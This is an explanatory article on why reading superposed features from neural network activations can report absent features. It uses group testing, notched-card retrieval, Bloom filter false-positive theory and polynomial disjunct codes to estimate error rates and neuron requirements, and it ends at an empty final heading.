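# False feature detections in neural networks and what group testing and Bloom filter theory predict about them

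## How can a network appear to contain a feature that is absent?

A false feature detection occurs when someone inspects a neural network's internal activity as it processes an input, finds the pattern that normally accompanies some property, such as "the text is in French", and reports the property although the input lacks it. One source of such errors is overlap. Networks seem to represent more properties than they have internal units, so properties share units, and several properties that are present can together produce the pattern of one that is absent. Engineers met the same error long ago in pooled blood tests, in library cards with notched edges and in the Bloom filter, a data structure that saves memory by accepting a few wrong answers. We can use the mathematics of those older problems to work out how often the error should occur in a network and what it takes to prevent it.

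### Neurons, features and superposition

An artificial neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers produced by the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. For any one input, a layer's activations are the only information available to the next layer or to an outside reader of that layer.

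A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. In image models, some neurons respond to a single feature, such as a curve at a particular angle. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where most neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated features.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the network began to store extra ones by letting them overlap. This overlap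 causes interference, the part of a feature's readout that comes from other active features. As the paper puts it, "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating". The network still benefits from the overlap as long as features are seldom active together.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of superposition, under which features must overlap and some decoder must be able to recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. If features overlap so much that no decoder can separate them, the layer has not stored them in any useful sense.

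### A false detection on six neurons

The error is easiest to see if every neuron is either on or off. Each feature then has a neuron code, the set of neurons it switches on. The layer has *n* neurons and *m* features, of which *k* are active on one input, and each code contains *w* neurons. The union is the set of neurons that at least one active feature switches on. The simplest way to read the layer is the cover readout, which reports a feature when every neuron in its code is on.

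Take six neurons, codes of three neurons each, and a recipe written in French that mentions no dog.

| Feature | Neuron code | Active on this input? | Cover readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is in French | 1, 2, 4 | yes | reported |
| The text is a recipe | 3, 4, 6 | yes | reported |
| The text mentions a dog | 1, 3, 6 | no | reported (false detection) |
| The text is a poem | 2, 5, 6 | no | not reported |

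The union of the French and recipe codes is {1, 2, 3, 4, 6}. Neuron 5 is off, which is enough to reject "poem". But "dog" appears to be present, because French activates neuron 1 and recipe activates neurons 3 and 6, which together complete the code for "dog". Neither feature could complete it alone, and no neuron has malfunctioned. A French recipe that does mention a dog would produce the same six activations, so no method of reading these neurons can tell the two texts apart without further information.

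Six neurons allow twenty codes of three neurons each. A network that used every code could represent twenty features, compared with six if each feature had its own neuron. But ten of the twenty codes fit inside the union above. Only two of those belong to active features, so the other eight would be false detections.

The cover readout reports feature *i* exactly when S(*i*) ⊆ U, where S(*i*) is the code of feature *i* and U is the union of the codes of the active features.

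This rule cannot miss an active feature, so its only errors are reports of features that are absent. An active feature switches on all of its own neurons, and in the on/off picture no other feature can switch them off, so its code always lies inside U. It follows that if a neuron is off, every feature whose code includes it must be inactive.

Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, prove this for the equivalent problem of finding defective items by testing mixtures of them, where a test is positive if the mixture contains at least one defective item. They also prove the stronger claim that the rule returns the largest set of items that could have produced the observed results. Their worked example has seven items and five tests. Two negative tests show that items 1, 3, 5 and 6 are not defective. Items 2 and 4 would explain the positive tests by themselves, but item 7, which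 corresponds to the dog, appears only in positive tests, so the rule marks it defective too.

### Where the mathematics came from

Group testing began with *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943). The United States was screening recruits for syphilis with one blood test per man, and nearly all the tests came back negative. Dorfman proposed mixing the blood of several men, say five, and testing the mixture. A negative result would clear all five, and after a positive one the laboratory would retest each man. The tests could detect heavily diluted antigen, so one infected sample was enough to turn a pool positive. At an infection rate of 1 per cent, pools of eleven would save 80 per cent of the tests. At 30 per cent, the best pool size was three, which would save only 1 per cent. Pooling therefore works well only when infections are rare, and superposition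 likewise depends on features being rare.

Dorfman's scheme put each man in one pool. Many later designs put each item in several pools, all fixed in advance, with the aim of identifying the defective items from the pattern of results without a second round. The test matrix, a table with one row per test and one column per item, records which items are in which pools. Each column is a code in the sense used above, because it lists the tests that the item would turn positive.

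Calvin Mooers, an American pioneer of information retrieval, arrived at overlapping codes through library work in the 1940s. In his system, Zatocoding, each document had a card with a row of positions along one edge, typically forty. Each subject heading had its own randomly chosen pattern of a few notches, and the patterns for all of a document's subjects were cut into the same row. To find the documents on a subject, an operator set pins at the positions in its pattern and shook the pack. The cards with a notch at every pin dropped, including an occasional card that was not about the subject but had the right notches from its other subjects. These were called "false drops", and the random patterns were meant to keep them rare, according to the biographical note *Calvin Northrup Mooers*. Of all the forerunners, the notched card is perhaps the closest to a layer of neurons, because it records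 several subjects on top of each other in a single row of positions.

Kautz and Singleton moved from random patterns to designed ones in their 1964 paper "Nonrandom Binary Superimposed Codes". Aldridge and colleagues know of no earlier appearance of the cover readout in the group-testing literature. The rule has since had many names, including the "naive decoder" in *Combinatorial Group Testing and Sparse Recovery Schemes with Near-Optimal Decoding Time* (2020) and COMP, short for combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit, which Aldridge and colleagues use. Research on the 1964 code construction continues. *On the Optimality of the Kautz-Singleton Construction in Probabilistic Group Testing* (2018) examines how good it is when small error rates are tolerable, and *Improved Constants in the Kautz-Singleton Construction for Probabilistic Group Testing* (2026) lowers the number of tests that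 its analysis requires.

Burton Bloom's filter of 1970 quickly checks whether an element belongs to a stored set. The filter is a row of bits, all zero at the start. To add an element, the program uses hash functions to turn it into a few effectively random positions, then sets the bits there to 1. To query an element, the program looks up its positions and returns "yes" if every bit there is 1. As *Meta-Learning Neural Bloom Filters* (2019) explains, a stored element must have set all of its own bits, so a false "no" is impossible, but collisions between positions can produce a false "yes". One of Bloom's examples was a program that hyphenates words. Most words follow simple rules and only the exceptions need a slow search on disk, so a false "yes" leads to only one needless search.

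The vocabularies line up as follows.

| Neural network | Letter | Group testing | Notched cards | Bloom filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | *n* in all | Test | Notch position | Bit |
| Neuron that is on | | Positive test | Notch | Bit set to 1 |
| Feature | *m* in all | Item | Subject heading | Any element one might query |
| Active feature | *k* at once | Defective item | Subject of the document | Stored element |
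| Neuron code | *w* neurons | Column of the test matrix | Notch pattern of a subject | Hash positions of an element |
| Union | | Set of positive tests | All notches on the card | All bits set to 1 |
| Cover readout | | COMP, naive decoder | Card drops if every pin meets a notch | Membership query |
| False detection | | Nondefective item marked defective | False drop | False positive |

Readers of the original works will need to check what each letter stands for. Aldridge and colleagues use *n* for the number of items, Shi and colleagues use *m* for the width of the layer, and descriptions of Bloom filters often use *k* for the number of hash functions.

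### Where the analogy is an idealisation

The on/off picture only partly describes a small network that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They grouped sixteen true-or-false inputs into eight pairs and trained the network, which had sixteen hidden neurons, to answer "true" whenever both members of at least one pair were true. When they sorted the trained weights, they found neuron codes. The two inputs of a pair had positive weights on the same set of neurons, and those neurons responded strongly when both inputs were true.

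The activations, however, were graded. Each neuron in a code computed roughly ReLU(x + y − b), where x and y are the two inputs and b was set by training. A neuron can therefore be faintly on, and two features that share it can push it higher than either would alone, whereas a blood pool tests positive whether it contains one infected sample or two. Anyone reading such a layer has to choose a threshold for "on", which makes missed detections possible again. Dorfman had already encountered this problem when he considered pooling chemical samples, where a test of the mixture measures the average impurity. With pools of five, a laboratory that wants to catch every bad batch must retest whenever the average exceeds a fifth of the permitted limit, and many of those retests will find nothing wrong. A higher threshold reduces retesting but misses some bad batches, and he knew of no simple general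 formula for how many.

Negative weights break the guarantee against missed detections more directly. Shi and colleagues give a minimal example in which two features share a single number, one adding 1 to it and the other subtracting 1. Either feature can be read when it is active alone, but when both are active the number is zero and neither can be detected. But negative weights can also suppress false detections. In the network of Adler and colleagues, inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs but share neurons 0 and 4, so together they produce part of the signal for "true". Neuron 3 also responds to this combination, and its negative weight to the output offsets the error.

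Elhage and colleagues, like most of the field, treat features as directions rather than sets of neurons, so each feature adds its own list of positive and negative amounts across the layer. A neuron code is the special case where the amounts are equal on *w* neurons and zero elsewhere, and the overlap between two codes is then the number of neurons they share. In general, though, the number of shared neurons can be a misleading measure of interference. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles can both act on every neuron in a layer without interfering, because the positive and negative contributions cancel in the readout.

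A laboratory that pools samples has a record of which samples went into which pool, but training sets a network's codes without leaving such a record. For most trained networks, researchers must first estimate what the features are and how the network represents them, so a false report can come from a bad estimate as well as from overlap.

Training need not produce random or well-separated codes. The network of Adler and colleagues had sixteen neurons for eight pairs, enough to give each pair its own neuron, but after training the pairs shared neurons, and neuron 4 served four of them. Adler and colleagues suspect this happens because far more solutions have overlapping codes than separate ones. The code for inputs 3 and 11 was {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15}, that for inputs 9 and 13 was {0, 6, 8, 14}, and that for inputs 5 and 12 was {6, 8, 9, 10, 15}. If the first two pairs are true and the third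 is not, and each neuron is treated as simply on or off, then four of the five neurons in the third code are on, and only neuron 9, which is off, prevents a false detection.

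## How often will an absent feature be detected as more features become active?

In the small network of Adler and colleagues, a single neuron that was off prevented a false detection. Such a neuron is much less likely to exist when many other features are active, because each of them switches on more of the layer. For codes chosen at random, the formula that Burton Bloom gave for his filter in 1970 gives the probability of a false detection, which rises steeply with the number of active features. In a layer of 1,000 neurons that represents 100,000 features with 20 neurons each, the cover readout makes about one false detection in 37,000 inputs when 20 features are active, and about 1,200 per input when 80 are active.

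### The rate for random codes

If each code is an independent random set of *w* of the *n* neurons, the rate follows in four steps, shown here with *n* = 1,000, *w* = 20 and *k* = 40.

1. A given neuron belongs to a given code with probability w/n, which is 0.02. One active feature therefore leaves it off with probability 0.98.
2. The neuron stays off only if all *k* active features leave it off. The probability is (1 − w/n)^k, or 0.98^40, which is 0.446.
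3. The expected share of neurons that are on is what remains, r = 1 − (1 − w/n)^k, or 0.554.
4. An absent feature has *w* neurons in its code, and each is on with probability *r*. The cover readout reports the feature if all of them are on, which happens with probability of about r^w. Here that is 0.554^20, or 7.5 in a million.

The probability of falsely detecting any one absent feature is small, but the readout tests every feature that the layer can represent. The expected number of false detections per input is therefore (m − k) × r^w, which is 0.75 with 100,000 features. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *k*.

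| Active features, *k* | Share of neurons on, *r* | Chance of detecting a given absent feature, r^w | Expected false detections per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.8 in 10^15 | 0.0000000002 |
| 20 | 33% | 2.7 in 10 billion | 0.00003 |
| 30 | 45% | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.014 |
| 40 | 55% | 7.5 in a million | 0.75 |
| 60 | 70% | 8.6 in 10,000 | 86 |
| 80 | 80% | 1.2 in 100 | 1,200 |
| 160 | 96% | 45 in 100 | 45,000 |

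At *k* = 40, the readout lists the 40 active features and, on roughly half of all inputs, at least one absent feature. At *k* = 80, it lists the 80 active features along with about 1,200 absent ones, so about 94 per cent of its reports are wrong. A fifth of the neurons are still off at that point, but the 20 neurons in an absent feature's code now have a more than 1 per cent chance of all being on, and there are 100,000 codes.

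Broder and Mitzenmacher (2004), in *Network Applications of Bloom Filters*, derive the Bloom filter rate in much the same way. They also explain why step 4 can use the expected share of neurons that are on, even though the actual share varies from one set of active features to the next. In a large filter, the two are nearly always close. With 40 active features in the example, the union contains 554 neurons on average, with a standard deviation of only about 9.

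### Why doubling the active features does far more than double the errors

When few features are active, their codes hardly overlap, so the fraction of neurons that are on is close to kw/n. The false detection rate is then close to (kw/n)^w, which grows in proportion to k^w. The exponent is w because an absent feature is detected only when each of the w neurons in its code also belongs to the code of an active feature. Each neuron could be shared with any of the k active features, so there are k^w ways for this to happen.

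Doubling *k* in this regime multiplies the rate by up to 2^w, which is about a million for codes of 20 neurons. The factor shrinks as more neurons in the layer turn on. If a share *r* of the neurons is on, adding a second, equally large group of active features raises the share to r(2 − r), because a neuron stays off only if neither group turns it on. The rate therefore grows by a factor of (2 − r)^w. In the example, going from 10 active features to 20 multiplies the rate by 154,000, from 20 to 40 by about 28,000, and from 40 to 80 by about 1,600. From 80 to 160 the factor is only 37, mostly because the rate is already approaching its ceiling of one.

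Adding a 21st active feature more than doubles the expected number of false detections per input, and adding a 41st raises it by 38 per cent, from below one to above one.

Measurements at low density are therefore a poor guide to what happens at higher density. Someone who tested the example layer on 10,000 inputs with 20 active features each would probably see no false detections, since the expected total is 0.27. At four times that density, the expected number is 1,200 per input. Linear extrapolation would greatly underestimate this increase, and even the k^w rule is only approximate outside the sparsest inputs. At *k* = 10 it already overstates the rate sixfold, because it ignores the overlap between the active features' codes.

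*Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) applies the same arithmetic to a theory of the brain. It models a patch of cortex as a population of on/off neurons in which each pattern switches on a small, fixed number. Several patterns can be combined into a union, and a false match occurs when a new random pattern seems to be among them. With 1,024 neurons and 20 per pattern, the probability of a false match is about 1 in 5.5 billion when the union holds 20 patterns, and still under 1 in 100,000 when it holds 40. With only 2 neurons per pattern, the probability is 1 in 680 for a union of 20 patterns.

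Ahmad and Hawkins present these numbers as evidence that unions are reliable, and they are right when a readout tests for a single pattern. Errors add up when it has to check a large vocabulary. Their setting is almost the same as the example here, and its formula gives a false match rate of 5.5 in a million for a union of 40 patterns. Checking 100,000 possible patterns at that rate produces an average of about one false match for every two unions. Ahmad and Hawkins also warn that a union eventually saturates, after which almost any random pattern will match it.

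There is a little evidence of this saturation curve inside a language model. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, fitted the Bloom filter formula to one component of GPT-2 small that detects repeated words. The fit used only five data points, and two similar components did not follow the formula.

### Larger codes are harder to cover but fill the layer faster

So far the code size has been fixed at 20. Choosing it means balancing what Broder and Mitzenmacher call "two competing forces". A larger code gives an absent feature more chances to include a neuron that is off, but it also makes each active feature turn on more neurons, so fewer remain off.

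The best compromise has a neat form. When *w* is small compared with *n*, the share of neurons off is close to p = e^(−kw/n), which can be rearranged to w = −(n/k) ln p. The logarithm of the false-detection rate is w ln(1 − p), and substituting for *w* gives

ln(rate) = −(n/k) × ln(p) × ln(1 − p).

Swapping *p* and 1 − *p* leaves this expression unchanged, and its lowest point is in the middle, at p = 1/2. The best code size is therefore the one at which half the neurons are on:

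w = (n/k) ln 2, with a false-detection rate of 2^(−w).

Each neuron in the code then has an even chance of showing that the feature is absent. The rate also equals 0.6185^(n/k), so with the best codes it depends only on the feature density k/n. In Broder and Mitzenmacher's example of eight bits per stored element, the rate is just over 2 per cent.

For 1,000 neurons, the formula gives code sizes of about 35 neurons at *k* = 20, 17 at *k* = 40 and 9 at *k* = 80. The next table shows the expected number of false detections for these sizes and for the original 20-neuron codes at each value of *k*.

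| Code size, *w* | *k* = 20 | *k* = 40 | *k* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.009 | 2.2 | 250 |
| 17 | 0.00007 | 0.67 | 690 |
| 20 | 0.00003 | 0.75 | 1,200 |
| 35 | 0.000006 | 6.6 | 12,000 |

Codes of 35 neurons are the best of the four at *k* = 20 and the worst at both higher densities. They switch on half the layer with 20 active features, 76 per cent with 40 and 94 per cent with 80. This matters for a neural network because a layer uses the same weights, and so the same codes, whether few or many features are active. A Bloom filter's designer can usually estimate how many elements the filter will hold and size the codes to suit.

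If codes are the best size for *k* active features, half the neurons are on when *k* features are active and three quarters are on when 2*k* are. Doubling the number of active features therefore raises the false detection rate from (1/2)^w to (3/4)^w, where *w* is the number of neurons in each code. That is a factor of 1.5^w, or about a thousand for codes of 17 neurons.

At *k* = 80, the layer's main problem is that it has too few neurons, and the wrong code size does rather little of the damage. Codes of 17 neurons give 690 false detections per input. Codes of 9 neurons, which a designer would choose knowing that 80 features would be active, still give 250. Resizing the codes therefore reduces false detections by a factor of less than three, while doubling the density increased them by a factor of a thousand.

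The optimum is also fairly flat, so small errors in *w* have little effect. The formula for the optimal *w* gives slightly high values in small layers. Burns (2019), in *On Occupancy Moments and Bloom Filter Efficiency*, computed the exact optimum for 1,000 bits and 20 stored elements, the sparsest case in the table. The best code size is 33, and the formula gives 34.7. For 64 bits and 4 elements, the best is 9 and the formula gives 11.

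### How many neurons would keep false detections rare?

The per-feature rate can now be turned into a requirement on the whole layer. Let δ be the expected number of false detections that one is willing to accept per input. With the best code size, the expected number over all features is about m × 2^(−w), so the codes need at least log2(m/δ) neurons each. Since the best size is also (n/k) ln 2, the layer needs

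n ≈ k × log2(m/δ) / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × k × log2(m/δ).

For 100,000 features, with 40 active at once and one false detection allowed per input, this gives about 960 neurons. Allowing only one false detection per hundred inputs raises the number of neurons to about 1,340. A layer with 1,000 neurons can support about 41 active features under the looser standard and 30 under the stricter one.

The number of neurons required depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many features there are. With 40 active features and δ = 1, going from 100,000 features to a million raises the requirement from 960 neurons to 1,150. Going from 40 active features to 80, with the total still at 100,000, raises it from 960 to about 1,920. The number of features a layer could store is therefore a poor measure of how many can be detected reliably at the same time, and counting only stored features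 can make superposition look as if it needs almost no extra neurons. For 100,000 features and δ = 1, the limit on feature density is about 4 per cent, or one active feature for every 24 neurons.

The requirement assumes that the designer knew *k* in advance. If codes are sized for δ = 1 at some density and the density then doubles, the expected number of false detections rises to roughly m^0.585, or about 840 for 100,000 features. The same doubling would produce more false detections in a layer with more features, even if that layer started with larger codes and the same expected number of errors.

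Broder and Mitzenmacher show that any scheme using on/off neurons, with no missed detections and a false-detection rate of ε, needs at least about k × log2(1/ε) neurons. A Bloom filter with the best code size needs 1.44 times as many, so a better arrangement could save at most about that factor. Their proof counts the sets of active features that each on/off pattern of the layer can represent. That number is limited because the readout must report every feature in the set for that pattern, and the 2^n patterns must together cover every possible set. The approximation holds when the scheme is allowed many more false detections than there are active features, so it does not settle how much a better scheme could save when δ is near one.

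### Why group testing arrives at the same constant

Group testers ask for something slightly different. They want the probability of any mistake, over the whole population of items, to approach zero as the population grows. Yet the number of tests that they need has the same leading term. Johnson, Aldridge and Scarlett (2016), in *Performance of Group Testing Algorithms With Near-Constant Tests-per-Item*, prove that the cover readout has a threshold at

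n = (1 / ln 2) × k × log2(m).

These results assume that *k* grows as a fixed power of *m*, with an exponent below one, and that each item joins nearly the same number of randomly chosen tests. As *m* grows, the probability of a perfect result tends to one if the number of tests is above the threshold by any fixed percentage, and to zero if it is below by any fixed percentage.

A shorter proof in *Improved Group Testing Rates with Constant Column Weight Designs* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2016) makes the link to Bloom filters clear. A nondefective item is mistaken for a defective one only if all of its tests are positive. The probability of that is the share of all tests that are positive, raised to the power of the number of tests per item, which is again r^w. The readout succeeds if none of the *m* − *k* nondefective items is misclassified, and the best number of tests per item makes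 half of all tests positive.

The constant comes from two requirements. When half the neurons are on, each neuron in an absent feature's code halves the chance of a false detection, so about log2(m) neurons per code reduce the expected number of false detections over *m* features to one. The *k* active features, with *w* neurons each, make *kw* placements, some of which overlap, and random placements fill half of a layer of *n* neurons when kw = n ln 2. In the example with *k* = 40 and *w* = 17, the 680 placements land on about 500 different neurons. Dividing *kw* by ln 2 therefore gives the layer size at which half the neurons stay off. The same division appears in group testing and Bloom filter theory because codes are placed at random and read by the same rule in both.

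The threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many features. If a layer has 10 per cent more neurons than the formula requires, the expected number of false detections is m^(−0.1), or about 0.3 for 100,000 features. With 10 per cent fewer neurons, it is about 3. At realistic sizes, false detections therefore increase steeply but not abruptly around the threshold.

Johnson and colleagues also show that keeping the codes nearly equal in size helps. In the older and simpler design, each item joins each test independently with a fixed probability, so some items end up in many tests and others in few. The constant for that design is 1.88 instead of 1.44, so the more even design needs 23 per cent fewer tests. *Improved Constants in the Kautz-Singleton Construction for Probabilistic Group Testing* proves that a deliberately designed code can also reach 1.44, so the placement need not be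 random.

Uneven code sizes cause many more false detections in the running example. If each of the 1,000 neurons joins each code independently with probability 0.02, the expected number rises from 0.75 to about 13, even though the average code still has 20 neurons and 40 active features still switch on 55 per cent of the layer. Features with unusually small codes account for the increase. An absent feature still has the same average number of neurons off, but it is more likely to have none off.

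### Corrections to Bloom's formula

For decades, textbooks and papers gave a slightly wrong formula for the Bloom filter's false positive rate, (1 − (1 − 1/n)^(kw))^w. *On the False-Positive Rate of Bloom Filters* (Bose, Guo and colleagues, 2004; journal version 2008) showed that the true rate is higher whenever a code has two or more positions. The formula describes the usual software version of the filter, in which the program picks each position of a code independently and may pick the same one twice.

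Their smallest example has two bits, one stored element and two positions per code. Half the time, the stored element's two positions fall on the same bit, so only one bit is on and a random query's positions are both on with probability 1/4. Otherwise both bits are on, so the query's positions are always both on. The true rate is the average of 1/4 and 1, which is 5/8. The usual formula first averages the share of bits on, which gives 3/4, and then squares it to get 9/16.

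The error is to average the fullness of the filters before raising it to a power. Christensen, Roginsky and Jimeno (2010), in *A new analysis of the false positive rate of a Bloom filter*, describe it as the difference between two experiments. One computes a single rate from the average fullness of many filters, and the other computes a rate for each filter and averages the rates. The second gives the rate that users of filters experience. Because the rate is a high power of the fullness, a filter that is slightly too full adds more errors than an equally underfilled one removes. Christensen and colleagues also corrected a sign in the exact formula of Bose and colleagues and gave a method of computing it that remains stable for large filters.

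The usual formula underestimates a Bloom filter's false positive rate, but the error is small except in small filters. Almeida (2020) compares the formula with the exact rate in *A Case for Partitioned Bloom Filters*, using filters filled to their intended capacity. With eight positions per code, the exact rate is 14 per cent higher than the formula gives for a filter of 64 bits, about 2 per cent higher at 512 bits and 0.2 per cent higher at 4,096 bits.

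The same correction does not apply to the neuron codes in this section. Each code here has exactly *w* different neurons, and Burns proves that for such codes r^w is an upper bound on the true rate. Fluctuations in fullness still push the true rate up, but a second effect outweighs them. Once one neuron of the absent feature's code is found to be on, there is one fewer "on" neuron left for the others to coincide with. Bloom also assumed distinct positions, and his formula was the r^w derived above. Burns traces the confusion to later descriptions of the filter, which changed how it picks positions but still attributed the analysis to Bloom.

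Burns restates an exact formula for this case that dates from 1979. For the running example, it gives about 0.00002 false detections per input at *k* = 20, 0.68 at *k* = 40 and 1,170 at *k* = 80, compared with 0.00003, 0.75 and 1,200 from r^w. The approximation is therefore somewhat too high at low density and close at high density. Almeida shows that r^w is exact when the filter consists of *w* separate blocks and every code has one position in each.

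These corrections would not change a practical conclusion about a layer of 1,000 neurons, where two or three extra active features matter more than the choice of formula. The assumption that all codes have the same size is more questionable. Almeida found that ordinary Bloom filters have "weak spots", elements some of whose positions coincide, leaving fewer bits to check. In a 96-bit filter with eight positions per code, used in the 1980s to index words, a quarter of all elements are weak spots. When the filter is filled to capacity, it falsely reports these elements at least twice as often as the usual formula predicts.

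There is no reason to expect a trained network to give every feature the same number of neurons, and the codes that Adler and colleagues listed ranged from four to six neurons. Suppose that 1 per cent of the features in the running example had codes of 10 neurons instead of 20. With 40 features active, each of these features would have a false-detection rate about 365 times as high as each of the others. The 1,000 features with small codes would produce 2.7 false detections per input, while the other 99,000 would produce 0.74.

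## Can codes be designed so that false detections never happen?

Codes can be designed to prevent all false detections, provided the number of active features stays below a limit the designer sets in advance. The codes Kautz and Singleton introduced in 1964 can fit 29,791 features onto 961 neurons so that no 15 active features ever cause a false detection of another. But the number of neurons this guarantee requires grows roughly with the square of *k*, the number of active features. If the active features are random and rare errors are acceptable, the number of neurons only has to grow in proportion to *k*.

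### Disjunct codes

A set of neuron codes is *k*-disjunct if, for any *k* of the codes, every other code contains at least one neuron that none of the *k* codes use. Coding theorists call such a set a superimposed code, and combinatorialists call it a cover-free family. If at most *k* features are active, every absent feature has at least one neuron that is off, so the cover readout makes no errors.

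Even with six neurons, the number of features that can be safe depends heavily on *k*. Six neurons have twenty possible three-neuron codes, and none contains another, so all twenty features are safe as long as only one is active. Twenty is also the maximum for six neurons, by Sperner's theorem, which is the starting point of *A probabilistic variant of Sperner's theorem and of maximal r-cover free families* (Gilboa and Gueron, 2018). If two features can be active, the maximum falls to six, which is no better than giving each feature its own neuron. The smallest layer that can hold more features than neurons and still be safe with two active features has nine neurons, according to the known values listed in *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (Hu and Zhang, 2026).

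Changing the readout does not remove this requirement. If *k* − 1 active features cover another feature, the activations are the same whether or not that feature is active, as with the French recipe and the dog. Any scheme that always identifies up to *k* defective items must therefore use a (*k* − 1)-disjunct code, as Mazumdar (2011) notes in *Construction of Almost Disjunct Matrices for Group Testing*.

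The simplest way to make codes disjunct is to limit how much any two of them overlap. Suppose that each code has *w* neurons and that no two codes share more than *s*. Each active feature can then switch on at most *s* neurons of an absent feature's code, so *k* active features can switch on at most *ks* of them. At least one neuron stays off if

w > k × s.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the network of Adler and colleagues, the code {6, 8, 9, 10, 15} shares three neurons with one of the two codes considered earlier and two with the other. These overlaps add up to five, the size of the code, so counting them cannot rule out a false detection. But neuron 6 is counted twice because it is in both of the other codes. Neuron 9 is in neither, so it stays off and prevents the false detection.

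Random codes do badly on this test. In the layer of 1,000 neurons that represents 100,000 features with 20 neurons each, two codes share only 0.4 neurons on average. But there are five billion pairs of codes, and a few pairs probably share eight neurons. Since 20 is more than 2 × 8 but less than 3 × 8, the condition guarantees no false detections only when at most two features are active.

### Building codes from polynomials

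Kautz and Singleton kept overlaps small by using the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different quadratics cross at most twice. This is true because the difference between the two polynomials is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most *d*, which has at most *d* roots.

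The same is true in arithmetic modulo a prime number *q*, where the only numbers are 0 to *q* − 1 and sums and products wrap around. *q* has to be prime because modulo 8, for example, the polynomial x² − 1 has four roots (1, 3, 5 and 7). The construction also works in any finite field, which is a finite number system where one can divide by anything except zero. Finite fields exist for every size that is a power of a prime.

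The codes can now be built in four steps.

1. Choose a prime *q* and a maximum degree *d*.
2. Give each feature its own polynomial of degree at most *d*, with coefficients from 0 to *q* − 1. There are q^(d+1) such polynomials, which sets the number of features, *m*.
3. Arrange the neurons in a grid with *q* rows and *w* columns, where *w* is at most *q*. The layer has n = qw neurons.
4. In column *x*, let the feature with polynomial *f* use the neuron in row f(x). Its code then has one neuron in each column, or *w* in all.

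Two codes share a neuron only in a column where their polynomials have the same value, so they share at most *d* neurons. A polynomial's list of values is a codeword of a Reed-Solomon code, a standard tool for correcting errors in data.

With *q* = 3, three columns and polynomials of degree at most 1, there are nine neurons and nine features. Here are three of the features, with each neuron written as (column, row).

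| Polynomial | Values at x = 0, 1, 2 | Neuron code |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0, 1, 2 | (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | (0,1), (1,1), (2,1) |
| 2x + 1 | 1, 0, 2 | (0,1), (1,0), (2,2) |

Suppose the first two features are active and the third is absent. The first switches on neuron (2,2) of the third feature's code and the second switches on (0,1), but (1,0) stays off. Any two active features leave at least one neuron of an absent feature's code off, because each code has three neurons and shares at most one with any other.

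A layer with nine features on nine neurons saves no neurons, but the saving grows quickly with *q*. For *q* = 31, 31 columns and polynomials of degree at most 2, the layer has 31² = 961 neurons and 31³ = 29,791 features. Each code has 31 neurons and shares at most two with any other. Fifteen active features can therefore switch on at most 30 neurons of an absent feature's code, so at least one stays off.

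The same 961 neurons can hold more or fewer features, depending on the maximum degree.

| Maximum degree | Features, *m* | Largest overlap | Active features guaranteed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 961 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 29,791 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 923,521 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 28,629,151 | 4 | 7 |

If fewer features are active than the guarantee allows, the readout can tolerate some noise. With polynomials of degree at most 2 and ten active features, at least 11 neurons of an absent feature's code stay off. A readout that reports a feature when at least 26 of its 31 neurons are on would still be correct if noise flipped any five neurons.

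The spare neurons also help when some features switch neurons off, which can happen with negative weights. Group testers face a similar problem from "inhibitors", items that can hide a positive result. Mizunuma and Fujiwara (2026), in *Asymptotic Rate Bounds and Constructions for the Inclusive Variant of Disjunct Matrices*, study codes that limit how many of an item's tests the inhibitors can affect. The 961-neuron code also has this property. If ten features are active and five others suppress the neurons in their own codes, an active feature keeps at least 21 of its neurons on, while an absent one has at most 20 on. Mizunuma and Fujiwara prove that this protection need not change the order of growth in the number of neurons. It is enough for that number to be proportional to log *m* times the square of *k* or of the number of inhibitors, whichever is larger.

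### Sixteen features that cover another

The guarantee for 15 active features cannot be stretched to 16. Let *g* be the polynomial of an absent feature, and let the active features have the polynomials

g + x(x − 1), g + (x − 2)(x − 3), and so on up to g + (x − 28)(x − 29), together with g + (x − 30).

The first polynomial differs from *g* by x(x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1, so it uses the same neurons as *g* in columns 0 and 1. The second matches *g* in columns 2 and 3. The first fifteen cover columns 0 to 29, and the sixteenth covers column 30, so every neuron of the absent feature is on. All sixteen features exist because every polynomial of degree at most 2 belongs to some feature, and the same construction works against any feature in the layer.

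Many such sets exist, but they make up a tiny share of the total. About 1.4 × 10^42 of the 1.8 × 10^58 possible sets of sixteen features cover a given absent feature, so sixteen random features cover it with a probability of about 8 in 10^17. The probability that they cover at least one absent feature is about one in 440 billion.

In a random code of the same size, where each feature uses one randomly chosen neuron in each column, sixteen features would cover a given absent one with a probability of about 9 in 10^13, more than ten thousand times the probability for the polynomial code. The random code's probability is higher because some of its features share three or more neurons with the absent one. The polynomial code limits this overlap to two, so sixteen active features can cover all 31 of the absent feature's neurons only if almost none are covered twice.

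False detections would become common only if many more than sixteen random features were active. With random codes of this size, the expected number of false detections reaches one per input at about 38 active features.

### What a guarantee costs

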